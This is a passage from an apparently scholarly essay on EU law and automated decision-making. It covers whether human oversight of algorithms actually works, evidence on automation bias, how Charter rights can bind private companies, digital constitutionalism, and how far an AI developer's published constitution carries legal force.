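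How the EU makes the change may also matter. In its June note, the Council says that simplification should not revise the GDPR's core principles, a political commitment that the next Council presidency could abandon. It also says that the lack of an impact assessment made the proposal harder to examine, and this point could have legal consequences. In *Schecke* (2010), the Court of Justice annulled rules requiring publication of the names of farm subsidy recipients because the EU institutions had not properly considered less intrusive ways of informing the public. If the EU weakened Article 22 without considering milder ways to help companies, a challenger could use the same argument. The challenger would first have to show that the weaker rule limited a Charter right, which is easier for a rule about public authorities than for one about contracts.

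The minimum can also change, because the European Court of Human Rights calls the Convention a "living instrument" and considers how widely European states share a rule when deciding what a right requires. If nearly every member state kept a ban on solely automated decisions for decades, the Court might come to treat that ban as part of Article 8 of the Convention. Each country that replaces the ban with a rule allowing such decisions makes this less likely, so today's policy choices may affect what later judges regard as a right.

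## Does human oversight protect the people it is meant to protect?

A system that is lawful only because humans review its decisions should lose that justification when the review does not work. The Court of Justice came close to this view when it made the suitability of air passenger screening depend on officers' checks. If the officers approved every hit, passengers would be no safer from false suspicion than without them, and a government could hardly rely on the review to show that the intrusion was proportionate. Psychological evidence about whether people notice a computer's mistakes is therefore relevant to the proportionality test.

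The GDPR leads to a similar result. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) starts from the principle of accountability, which requires an organisation to take effective measures to protect personal data and be able to demonstrate them. An organisation that relies on a reviewer must therefore be able to show that the reviewer contributes to lawful, fair and accurate decisions. A single case file can't show this, because a reviewer who agreed with the software may have studied the case or approved the output without checking it. Lazcoz and de Hert would collect the evidence across many cases in the data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires even for many systems that only assist an official.

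### What the policies take for granted

Legislators have seldom asked for such evidence. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents from around the world and found that they rarely refer to research on whether people can oversee algorithms. Green sorted the documents by what they require.

| Demand | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
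|---|---|---|---|
| No decision "solely" by automation | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | A token reviewer is enough to avoid the rule |
| Human discretion over the result | 14 | Canada's directive for federal agencies | People tend to overrule algorithms in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | Nobody defines the word, and neither explanations nor training reliably solve the problem |

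Green uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, so the criticism does not apply to performance monitoring.

The main objection to human oversight is that people are bad at it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that companies automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine. A caseworker in this position has to judge a prediction she could not have made as well herself, often without knowing how the software reached it.

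Green also objects that oversight policies make bad systems seem acceptable and shift the blame for their failures onto the people overseeing them. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the investigators, though the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more careful, but they had not chosen the system. Madeleine Elish calls a person in their position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

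Green argues that the *Loomis* judgment contains a related contradiction. The Wisconsin court hoped that risk scores would improve sentencing, which they can do only if they change some sentences, yet it approved the use of this score because the judge would have passed the same sentence without it.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because people use it to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. The paper recommends asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether there is evidence of that effect. Regulators have begun to ask the first question. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act keep a system in the high-risk class if the person between the system and the decision cannot in fact overturn the result.

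### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads reviewers to accept wrong results, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject correct ones. How often they agree with the software does not show whether they are making either mistake. Suppose that in each of two offices, the software gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and reviewers overrule it 50 times, so they agree with it in 95% of cases. If the software was wrong all 50 times in the first office but right all 50 times in the second, the first is left with 50 mistakes and the second with 150.

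Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in the same share of cases, according to an external audit cited in the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, sees this as a reason to question whether the officers judged independently. The doubt is reasonable, but careful officers using a good system would agree with it just as often. Some official guidelines nevertheless treat frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is solely automated. An agency that took them literally might press its staff to overrule good software.

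Green cites several studies of officials, all from 2021 or earlier and so about older tools. London police officers judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly departed from risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The score leaves out much that matters, so a judge may have good reasons to detain someone despite a low score, but a racial difference between defendants with the same score is harder to justify. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen reported in 2023 that frontline officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgment, and these are the least likely to correct their mistakes.

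Expert oversight protects people only partly, because wrong recommendations can mislead experts too. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices were less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. In 2023, wrong suggestions from an AI made 27 radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their experience. Bauer cites another 2023 study, in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

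Other people trust software too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

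Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but it does not mention the opposite error, rejecting the system's output when it is correct. Training that only warned people not to trust the system could therefore comply with the article and still make decisions worse.

### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants", who did sums for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train models that predicted who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic"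 models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models did not use either.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. 460 decided alone, 474 saw a fair model's recommendations and 477 saw a generic model's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

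Despite the warning, the professionals were no less likely to follow the generic model than the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it turned into a preference for men. The fair model did not reduce bias based on nationality.

A biased model can evidently influence people who ignore much of its advice. When a model clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals still chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers paid them according to how well an applicant they had chosen had performed, and most would have earned more by always following either model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion.

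The Commission's own account of the study (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim follows from the results, but the second depends on what oversight is compared with. The professionals discriminated against women more with the generic model than without any model, but probably less than the generic model would have alone, since they ignored it so often. They also ignored the fair model, so they were hardly correcting for bias deliberately.

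The experiment was a hard test for the reviewers. It paid them for picking strong performers but not for avoiding discrimination. They also saw the same facts about each applicant as the generic model, so they had no other information to check its recommendation against. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

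### When people and software do better together

In a 2024 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of more than a hundred studies. According to Wilson and colleagues' summary, people working with AI performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together reduced performance on tasks that involved making decisions and improved it on tasks that involved creating something. When the AI was better than the people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, but otherwise it outperformed both.

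This is a demanding standard. If an official is right in 70% of cases, the software in 90% and the two together in 80%, the combination fails, even though it makes fewer mistakes than the official alone. Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to worse outcomes, which is true only compared with letting the model decide alone. That is the right comparison, however, when a government defends human review as a safeguard against the model's mistakes. As software improves, this defence will be harder to make for routine decisions that depend on prediction.

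There is also evidence from real work that people can correct a system's bias. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, searches its CV database for suitable candidates and contacts them about vacancies. Since 2023, an AI has recommended 100 candidates for each vacancy, and recruiters may consult or skip this list before doing their own search. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. They divided the share of women selected by the share of men selected, so 1 means equal treatment and a lower figure means women were less likely to be chosen.

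| How candidates were selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, with no human review | 0.70 |
| Recruiters choosing from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters searching without the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters consulting the list, then searching as well | 0.85 |

When recruiters reviewed the AI's list, their selection was fairer than the list itself but no fairer than their choices without it. The selection was fairest when they also looked for candidates the AI had not recommended. Closer attention seems to have helped too, since women were better represented among the candidates the recruiters contacted than among those they only saw in the search results.

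These figures do not prove that the combination caused the improvement. Recruiters chose when to consult the AI, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the two groups of vacancies may have differed. Kaya also works for Jobindex. The database hid candidates' names, photos and gender from the recruiters, which makes it hard to say why their choices were fairer. Equal rates of contact also do not show that the recruiters contacted the right people.

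Green mentions another encouraging case, from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A 2020 evaluation found that the staff overruled many of the algorithm's errors. The evidence suggests that reviewers sometimes succeed, and that an agency should have to find out whether its own reviewers do.

### What a reviewer needs

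The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. A reviewer must have a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that suit the job. The EDPS's examples show that the last condition depends heavily on the employer.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019), a computer compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper review because their targets rewarded the number of notices issued. Better training would have achieved little, since the staff were doing what their managers wanted.

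Reviewers may also lack real authority. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear rules about when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

Finding time for review is a persistent problem because agencies often buy software to save time. An agency that gave its reviewers enough time for every file might lose much of that saving, and should include the review time when it compares the system with the alternatives.

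Information matters most when it comes from outside the system. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could only review information the generic model had already used, whereas the Danish recruiters could search for other candidates. HMRC's payroll check also drew on outside evidence. An explanation of how the software reached its result is less useful than outside information. The EDPS cites one study in which explanations reduced people's reliance on an AI's wrong advice, and another in which they increased it. Explanations seem to help most when they are simple, the task is hard and people have something to gain from being right.

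Practice can improve reviewers' skill. Research cited by the EDPS found that trainees who see a system fail become less prone to automation bias, although Green points out that training does not eliminate it. The design of the work can also help. Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the machine's, as some radiologists do. Two people can assess the same case separately, although this doubles the labour. Airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans, then shows screeners whether they spotted them. This keeps screeners alert and records how often they miss something.

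### How to test the reviewers

That record is the kind of evidence a court would need. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to establish whether an organisation complies with Article 14 of the AI Act. An auditor can use a checklist to check, for example, whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Or researchers can observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect and correct bad results. Checklists are inexpensive, but an organisation could tick every box without preventing a single mistake.

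In the earlier example, the benefits agency's software flags 1,600 people correctly and 4,900 wrongly. The agency could test its reviewers by mixing files with known answers into their ordinary work. If they cleared 60% of the wrong flags and 10% of the correct ones, and did equally well on real files, they would clear 2,940 innocent people and 160 who committed fraud. The remaining flags would be 1,440 correct and 1,960 wrong, so 58% of the people whose payments the agency stopped would be innocent. A checklist would not reveal this error rate. A judge who knew it might accept the review as grounds for sending a letter asking for more information, but not for stopping someone's income.

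Such tests are expensive, and a result from one office may not apply to another, or to the same office after a software update. They also require a correct answer to compare reviewers' decisions with. An agency can establish whether a claimant lived abroad, but people disagree about what counts as a fair shortlist. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. They warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the organisation is allowed to justify it afterwards. Standards bodies are still working on the details, and they have more time because the AI Act's duties have been postponed.

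### Drop the duty, tighten it or move it

Given this evidence, a legislature could stop requiring routine review where it adds nothing. If software is more accurate than officials and they rarely catch its mistakes, their time may be better spent answering complaints. This would not satisfy those who hold that human involvement matters regardless of accuracy. Removing the reviewers and putting nothing in their place would also be dangerous, which is why Green opposes letting algorithms run by themselves.

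The legislature could instead keep the duty and strengthen it by requiring minimum review times, protection for staff who overrule the system, and regular tests. This makes most sense where mistakes are serious and reviewers have evidence of their own. It would also make oversight expensive, so some agencies might find that the software no longer saved them money, which would be useful to know before buying it.

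Green would shift the main responsibility from the reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and trustworthy, and why the decision does not depend too much on individual discretion. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be banned. An agency that planned to rely on human oversight would have to show by experiment that people could oversee the algorithm and that people and the algorithm together made better decisions. Researchers would usually test members of the public first, because this is quick and cheap, and then the officials themselves. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

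Under this proposal, HMRC would have had to show that its temporary staff could recognise a wrong travel match without the payroll check. A trial on a few hundred files would probably have exposed the problem before thousands of families lost their payments. The proposal's weakness is that it sets a much higher standard for new systems than for existing practice. Officials working without the software also make mistakes, which nobody may ever have measured, and those mistakes continue to harm people while an agency gathers evidence about the software. The agency should therefore also have to test its current decisions and compare them with those made using the software.

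Johann Laux, who also helped to distinguish gates from switches, starts from the idea that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. They separate powers and hold elections because officials may be mistaken or self-interested. Laux would apply the same principle to the people who oversee AI. The EDPS lists six elements of his proposal:

- organisations must justify their use of a system;
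- overseers serve for limited terms or rotate;
- several people or bodies decide together;
- each body has a narrow mandate;
- people can challenge the oversight in court;
- organisations publish how the oversight works and how well it performs in tests.

These rules address failures that a better-trained reviewer could not fix. An overseer on a fixed term has less reason to please the provider, and published test results would make humanwashing harder. But an institution can be as powerless as an individual reviewer. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS also warns that institutionalised distrust may fail if the organisation's own norms are biased, as the Joint Research Centre's interviews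 suggest they can be. Laux accepts that institutionalised distrust would not make AI systems free of risk.

Institutional oversight is better than individual reviewers at finding patterns of error, but a wrongly flagged parent still needs someone to review her case. Green doubts that these reviews work either. Many people never ask for one, and Green expects the reviewers to be no better at judging algorithms than anyone else. That prediction rests largely on experiments in which the reviewer had only the software's result and the information in the file. A parent who asks for a review can add outside evidence that reviewers of routine flags usually lack, such as payslips, a school letter or an explanation. The research is therefore a much stronger argument against relying on an official to approve each flag than against letting people contest the result.

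## Do these rights bind companies, or is the constitutional language an analogy?

A parent who contests a suspended benefit can rely on rights that bind the benefits office. Someone refused a bank loan may need the money just as badly, but constitutions mainly restrain the state, and the bank is not part of it. Lawyers and campaigners still use constitutional language about banks, online platforms and AI developers, and some companies use it about themselves. This language sometimes describes existing law, but sometimes it is only an analogy, which may be a good argument for a new law but gives nobody a legal claim today.

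Constitutional language states the law if it passes four tests:

1. A binding norm exists, such as a constitution or a treaty in force.
2. The norm addresses the actor in question.
3. A court can enforce it.
4. A specific duty follows from it, so that a judge could tell whether the actor has complied.

A welfare agency in an EU state generally meets these tests. The Charter binds it when it processes personal data under EU law, courts can review its decisions, and it must at least give reasons for them. The air passenger judgment meets the tests even more clearly, because the Court of Justice specified what the screening units had to do. But meeting the tests does not guarantee a ruling. The UK Home Office used its visa tool from 2015 to 2020. Popescu Ljungholm recounts that it withdrew the tool about two months after campaigners sued, before any court had decided whether the tool was lawful.

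### How the Charter reached private employers

For companies, the second test is the hardest. Article 51 of the Charter names EU bodies and member states but not companies. In 1976, before the Charter existed, the Court of Justice rejected a similar objection. It let Gabrielle Defrenne, a flight attendant, rely on the European treaty's equal pay rule against the airline Sabena, although the rule addressed only member states.

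The Court of Justice took the same approach to the Charter in 2018. Vera Egenberger had applied to a Protestant welfare organisation in Germany for a job that involved writing a report on racial discrimination. The organisation shortlisted her but did not interview her, apparently because she belonged to no church. German courts checked only whether a church employer's religious requirements were plausible. According to the extracts in FRA's *CJEU Case C-414/16 / Judgment* (2018), the Court held that Article 21, on discrimination, and Article 47, on effective remedies, are each enough on their own to give individuals a right. The German courts had to protect both rights in this dispute between private parties, and to set aside any national law that prevented them from doing so.

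*Bauer*, decided later that year, combined the cases of two German widows who wanted their late husbands' employers to pay for holidays the men had not taken. The main difference was that one employer was the city of Wuppertal and the other was a private businessman. German law did not entitle either widow to payment. FRA's *CJEU Joined Cases C-569/16 and C 570/16 Judgment* (2018) explains that the widow of the city's employee could invoke an EU directive against the city, but directives cannot impose duties on private parties. The other widow could still win because Article 31(2) of the Charter guarantees every worker paid leave. The judges reasoned that Article 51 does not settle whether individuals must comply with the Charter, so it does not rule this out altogether.

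A Charter right binds private parties only if it is mandatory and unconditional, meaning that it takes effect without further legislation. Article 27, on informing and consulting workers, failed this test in 2014 because it applies only under conditions laid down by EU and national law. Costamagna and Grossio (2026), in *Fundamental Rights and the Horizontal Enforcement of the EU Labour Legislation*, report the criticism that the test gives great weight to a phrase whose effect its drafters could hardly have foreseen. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, count four Charter articles that the court has tested in this way, three of which passed. The AI Act's preamble names 17 rights, and for most of them it is unclear whether anyone could invoke them against a bank, an insurer or an employer.

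Prechal (2020), a judge at the Court of Justice writing in a personal capacity, explains in *Horizontal direct effect of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the EU* why the law has moved in this direction. States have handed public functions to private companies, and many people now depend on decisions made in the on-demand economy. In older cases on free movement and nationality discrimination, the court had already bound sports associations and a group of Luxembourg hospitals, partly because they could impose their terms on people. That reasoning would also fit a dominant credit agency. But Prechal thinks that only a few Charter articles pass the test, and that protecting private parties from one another is primarily a job for legislators and enforcement authorities.

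### Reasons for a dismissal, and for a refused loan

In the closest case to an unexplained automated decision, which involved no computer, a Polish employer ended the fixed-term contract of a worker known as K.L. early without giving reasons. Polish law required written reasons only when an employer dismissed permanent staff. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that this difference breached EU rules on fixed-term work, but those rules were part of a directive and could not bind a private employer. The judges therefore relied on Article 47. According to FRA's *CJEU Case C-715/20 / Judgment* (2024), K.L. lacked information important for deciding whether to sue and for preparing the case. The Polish court had to set aside the national rule as far as necessary, even though both parties were private. The Court's press release, *A fixed-term worker must be informed of the reasons for the termination*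 (2024), presents this as a matter of the worker's fundamental right to an effective remedy.

A borrower who doesn't know why software rejected her is in a similar position, but the ruling may help her less than it seems. Polish law already required employers to give reasons to permanent staff, so a judge only had to extend an existing duty. If no statute required lenders to explain refusals to anyone, a judge would have to create the duty. Prechal sees little difference between using the Charter to set aside a national rule and using it as a direct source of obligations, because both change what private parties owe each other. Extending the Polish duty did change what K.L.'s employer owed, but the difference could decide the borrower's case if there is no duty to extend.

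She has a better claim if the lender discriminated against her, since Article 21 binds private parties directly, but only "in a field covered by EU law". EU directives prohibit discrimination by race and sex in services such as lending, but no comparable directive covers religion or age outside employment. In practice she would rely mainly on the GDPR, as in the *SCHUFA* judgment and the fine against Uber. Legislators can narrow these statutory protections.

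The distinction is now urgent for platform workers because the deadline for implementing the EU's platform work directive has passed. If a country has missed it, a driver can't invoke the directive itself against a private platform. Costamagna and Grossio suggest two ways around this. The duty to tell workers about automated systems gives effect to Article 31 of the Charter, on fair working conditions, which they consider directly enforceable. The duty to inform workers' representatives gives effect to Article 27, which is not directly enforceable, but Article 47 might fill the gap because representatives who know nothing about a system cannot prepare a case against it. They warn that *K.L.* may remain an isolated ruling. They also argue that Article 47 cannot supply the directive's protection against dismissal, because whether a dismissal was lawful is the question a worker brings to court,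 not information she needs beforehand.

The same limit seems to apply to the directive's requirement that a human decide whether to suspend a worker's account. A driver can challenge a suspension in court whether a person or a program imposed it, so Article 47 doesn't obviously entitle her to a human decision. She would have to rely on Article 31, whose first paragraph gives workers the right to working conditions that respect their dignity. The only part of Article 31 that the Court of Justice has so far enforced between private parties is the right to paid leave, in the second paragraph.

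### Can dignity bind a bank?

The court has not decided whether Article 1 of the Charter, on dignity, applies between private parties. Its wording does not make it conditional on national law, and some scholars consider dignity an exception that binds everyone. National constitutions sometimes go further than the Charter. Eurac Research points to Article 41 of the Italian constitution and Article 106 of the Greek one, which forbids private enterprise to develop "at the expense of freedom and human dignity".

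Provisions like these clearly allow the state to restrain business. In *Omega* (2004), the Court of Justice accepted that the German city of Bonn could ban a commercial game in which players shot at each other with lasers, because the authorities considered simulated killing an affront to dignity. The company had to obey the city's ban, but the judgment did not establish that an offended customer could have sued the company.

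Dignity is also hard to apply to companies in principle. When a Charter right binds private parties, judges balance it against the other side's rights, as they had to do between Egenberger and the church. A bank's rights include the freedom to conduct a business. If dignity is inviolable, courts cannot weigh it against the bank's rights, so judges have good reason either to define dignity narrowly or to leave such disputes to more specific rights. Even if they applied it, the fourth test would remain, because dignity would not determine whether a bank should offer review through a loan officer, an ombudsman or a court.

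### When the state must control the company

A person can sometimes challenge a company's conduct indirectly, by complaining that the state failed to protect her from it. A private company fired Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer, after recording his online messages, including intimate ones to his fiancée. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had violated his right to private life because its courts had not properly examined whether the employer had warned him about the monitoring, how extensive the monitoring was, and whether less intrusive methods would have worked. The court also listed such questions for national courts to consider in future cases. The judgment was against Romania rather than the employer, and Bărbulescu received only legal costs.

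Positive obligations thus pass the second test because the claim is against the state rather than the company. They are weaker on the fourth because states can usually choose how to protect people. A country that let banks use software to refuse loans without an explanation or any way to complain might breach Article 8 of the Convention, but it could cure the breach with a regulator, a right to reasons or better access to the courts.

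German judges have derived more specific duties by reading constitutional values into private law. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the case of a football fan whom a club had banned from stadiums across Germany. It held that organisers who open large events to the general public, and whose decisions can shut people out of social life, may not exclude anyone arbitrarily. They must normally hear the person first and give reasons on request. The fan still lost, because the club had sufficient grounds. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, applied similar reasoning to Facebook. It held the company's terms invalid because they did not guarantee that it would tell users about deleted posts, warn them before suspending an account, explain why and reconsider after hearing their reply.

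These two judgments require private companies to provide almost everything that the right to an effective remedy requires of an agency, except an independent tribunal, which the courts provide. Neither requires a human to make the first decision. Both also depend on the company's power over people's participation in public life, so a customer who can choose from ten lenders would find it harder to rely on the judgments than one whom every lender refuses because of the same score.

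### State action and the UN principles

The US constitution draws the line more sharply. With few exceptions, such as the ban on slavery, it restrains only government, so a claimant must first show "state action". In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court listed some situations in which a private body counts as a state actor, including when it performs a function that traditionally only government performed, when the government compels it to act, and when the two act jointly. The Court held that a non-profit running public-access television channels in New York on the city's behalf was not a state actor.

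The due process clause therefore does not bind a bank that rejects a borrower by algorithm, however opaque its software. The borrower has a statutory right to reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A public authority cannot escape its duties under the clause by buying software, as the Houston teachers' case illustrates.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply human rights standards to companies but do not legally bind them. They restate the state's duty to protect people from abuses by companies and add that companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. Under the principles, a company should examine how its activities may harm people, act on what it finds and help to remedy harm it has caused. For an automated system, that would plausibly include testing it and giving people a way to complain. The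 principles expressly create no new obligations in international law, and no court can hear a claim based on them alone.

They can still influence binding law. In 2021 a Dutch court used them to interpret the oil company Shell's duty of care over its carbon emissions. An appeal court cancelled the resulting order in 2024, but accepted that human rights help to define the duty. The EU also made part of the responsibility binding on very large companies in a 2024 directive, which it has since delayed and narrowed.

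### Digital constitutionalism and its critics

Some scholars think asking whether existing constitutions bind companies misses a larger change. Celeste (2020), in *Constitutionalism in the Digital Age*, starts from how the digital revolution has changed people's relations with one another, and uses "digital constitutionalism" to mean the values and ideals that guide varied responses, including new legislation and the many declarations of internet rights. Giovanni De Gregorio argues that platforms now exercise power like that of public authorities, since they write rules, enforce them and settle disputes. On this view, Europe's answer is a third way between leaving the digital world to the market and putting it under state control.

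The strongest evidence for this account is EU legislation. The Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove a post and to let users complain. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make those decisions solely by automated means. Constitutional ideas about fair procedure evidently influenced this duty of human review, but it binds private companies because the EU enacted it, whether or not anyone calls it constitutional.

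Róisín Costello objects to calling companies' own governance arrangements constitutional. Costello argues that constitutionalism requires at least limits on those in power, binding rules that enforce those limits, clear rules for the people governed, and a right for the governed to insist that their rulers obey the rules. Facebook's Oversight Board resembles a court in that it reviews some of the company's decisions on posts, but the company created it voluntarily and is not bound by its recommendations on general policy. Costello calls such arrangements "private policy" and warns that constitutional vocabulary gives them unearned legitimacy.

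Petros Terzis doubts that better safeguards would solve the problem. Users can only accept a platform's terms or leave, whereas citizens can in principle help change their constitution. Terzis adds that corporate power is much older than the internet, and that law helped create it through contracts and property rights. Adding rights to deal with platforms as if they were a new and exceptional problem leaves that legal foundation unchanged. For example, people can debate the design of a cookie banner but not whether companies should track them across the web.

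A Dutch Uber driver could make a similar complaint. The law entitles her to a human decision before the platform blocks her account, but not to a vote on the pay formula. This is a serious limit on procedural rights, but a less persuasive reason to do without them, because a driver who can't contest a false accusation of fraud is worse off whatever theory of corporate power one holds.

According to Yilma's *Reimagining digital constitutionalism*, critics mainly object to applying the old and demanding idea of constitutionalism to ordinary regulation and self-regulation. This objection is much stronger against self-regulation. A 2023 post on Verfassungsblog also argues that public lawyers have no particular right to insist that cyberspace adopt their values. That is reasonable for a hobby forum that people can easily leave, but less so for a credit agency, because people don't choose to be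 in its database.

### Does EU legislation fall short of the Charter?

Popescu Ljungholm makes nearly the opposite complaint, that scholars treat the Charter as a distant ideal when it is binding law. She argues that Articles 1, 21 and 47 rank above ordinary EU legislation, so a regulation that falls structurally short of them is legally deficient. In her view, the GDPR falls short because adding a token human reviewer can remove a decision from the scope of Article 22, and because that article does not require companies to check for discrimination before using a system. She also finds the AI Act deficient because its heaviest duties rest on providers, while many commercial users need not assess the effect on fundamental rights.

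She overstates the last point, because Article 27 of the Act covers credit scoring and some insurance pricing, which she says it leaves out. It does leave out private recruiters and most platforms. To close this gap, she proposes assessments that outsiders verify and the public can read. She would also set minimum standards for human review, giving reviewers access to the underlying data and protection when they overrule the software, and requiring them to record the substance of their review. She would give regulators the staff they need to audit complex systems and legally require data protection and AI authorities to cooperate.

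Whether the Charter requires these reforms depends on how a law falls short. The argument succeeded in *Test-Achats* (2011). An EU directive banned sex discrimination in insurance but let member states indefinitely exempt premiums based on statistics about men and women. The Court of Justice struck down the exemption because it contradicted equality under the Charter. Insurers across the EU had to change their prices, although none was a defendant in the case.

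That directive permitted what the Charter forbade, whereas the AI Act mostly adds duties for some companies and leaves others as they were. A court can strike down an unlawful permission much more easily than it can create a missing duty, and to create one it would first have to find that the EU was obliged to legislate. The missing duties matter less for public authorities, because the Charter binds them directly and can fill many of the gaps, than for companies, where the Charter's reach is weakest. Her reforms are therefore easier to defend as good policy inspired by the Charter than as something a judge could order.

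### A constitution for an AI model

In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution explaining the values and priorities it wants its Claude models to have, and it uses the document in training them. Anthropic cautions there that the legal sense of "constitution" can mislead, and that the intended meaning is closer to a person's constitution, or basic character. If a bank uses a Claude model to sort loan applications and the model treats an applicant unfairly, contrary to the published principles, she has no claim against Anthropic under those principles. She is not a party to them, no court applies them, and Anthropic can rewrite them when it likes.

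Other law still applies to both companies. Consumer law in the EU and the United States can penalise a business that misleads customers about its commitments, so published principles can matter legally. But the applicant may not be the developer's customer, and her rights against the bank come from the GDPR and equality law, regardless of what the developer has promised.

| Test | Welfare agency in the EU | Private lender in the EU | AI company's published principles |
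|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a binding norm? | Yes, the Charter and the Convention | Yes, the Charter | No |
| Does it address this actor? | Yes, the Charter where EU law applies | For a few rights, such as non-discrimination | Only by the company's own choice |
| Can a court enforce it? | Yes | Yes, for those rights | Not as constitutional rights |
| Does a specific duty follow? | Reasons, correction and effective review | Not to discriminate; a duty to explain is uncertain without a statute | None that affected people can claim |

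The constitutional analogy is most useful to people who write rules. It draws their attention to power that others cannot easily escape and gives them tested questions to ask: who can change the rules, who hears complaints, and whether that body is independent of the one that made the decision. The German ruling on Facebook and the complaint rules in the Digital Services Act both imposed duties based on answers to such questions. A company that voluntarily adopts similar procedures before the law requires them may also treat people better.

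Constitutional language is misleading when it implies that a company is in the same position as a state. A public authority must justify each intrusion on a right by a public purpose, while a bank may lawfully refuse a loan because it expects no profit. A company that weighs a customer's interests against its own is also judging its own case, which independent review is meant to prevent. And a loan applicant who mistakes an AI developer's constitution for a source of rights may complain to the developer, which owes her nothing under it, instead of asking the bank for an explanation and a human review.

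## Could the same duties be justified without fundamental rights?

The loan applicant's claims against her bank come from statutes, which a legislature can pass to make products safer, make administration fairer or reduce mistakes. If one of these aims justifies human oversight, monitoring and remedies as well as fundamental rights do, the duties may not depend on those rights.

### The case for starting from rights

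Advocates of rights developed much of their case in opposition to voluntary ethics codes, which technology companies had published in large numbers by 2019. Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019), in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, call AI ethics an "empty vessel" that anyone can fill with the content they prefer. They would put international human rights standards in its place, for four reasons:

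1. Human rights are internationally recognised, while the ethics codes do not agree with one another.
2. Protecting them is part of what makes a country a constitutional democracy, whereas most ethics codes have no particular vision of society behind them.
3. Human rights law has an established method for resolving conflicts between rights and other interests, and a large body of judgments that apply it.
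4. Courts and other institutions investigate complaints and enforce the standards.

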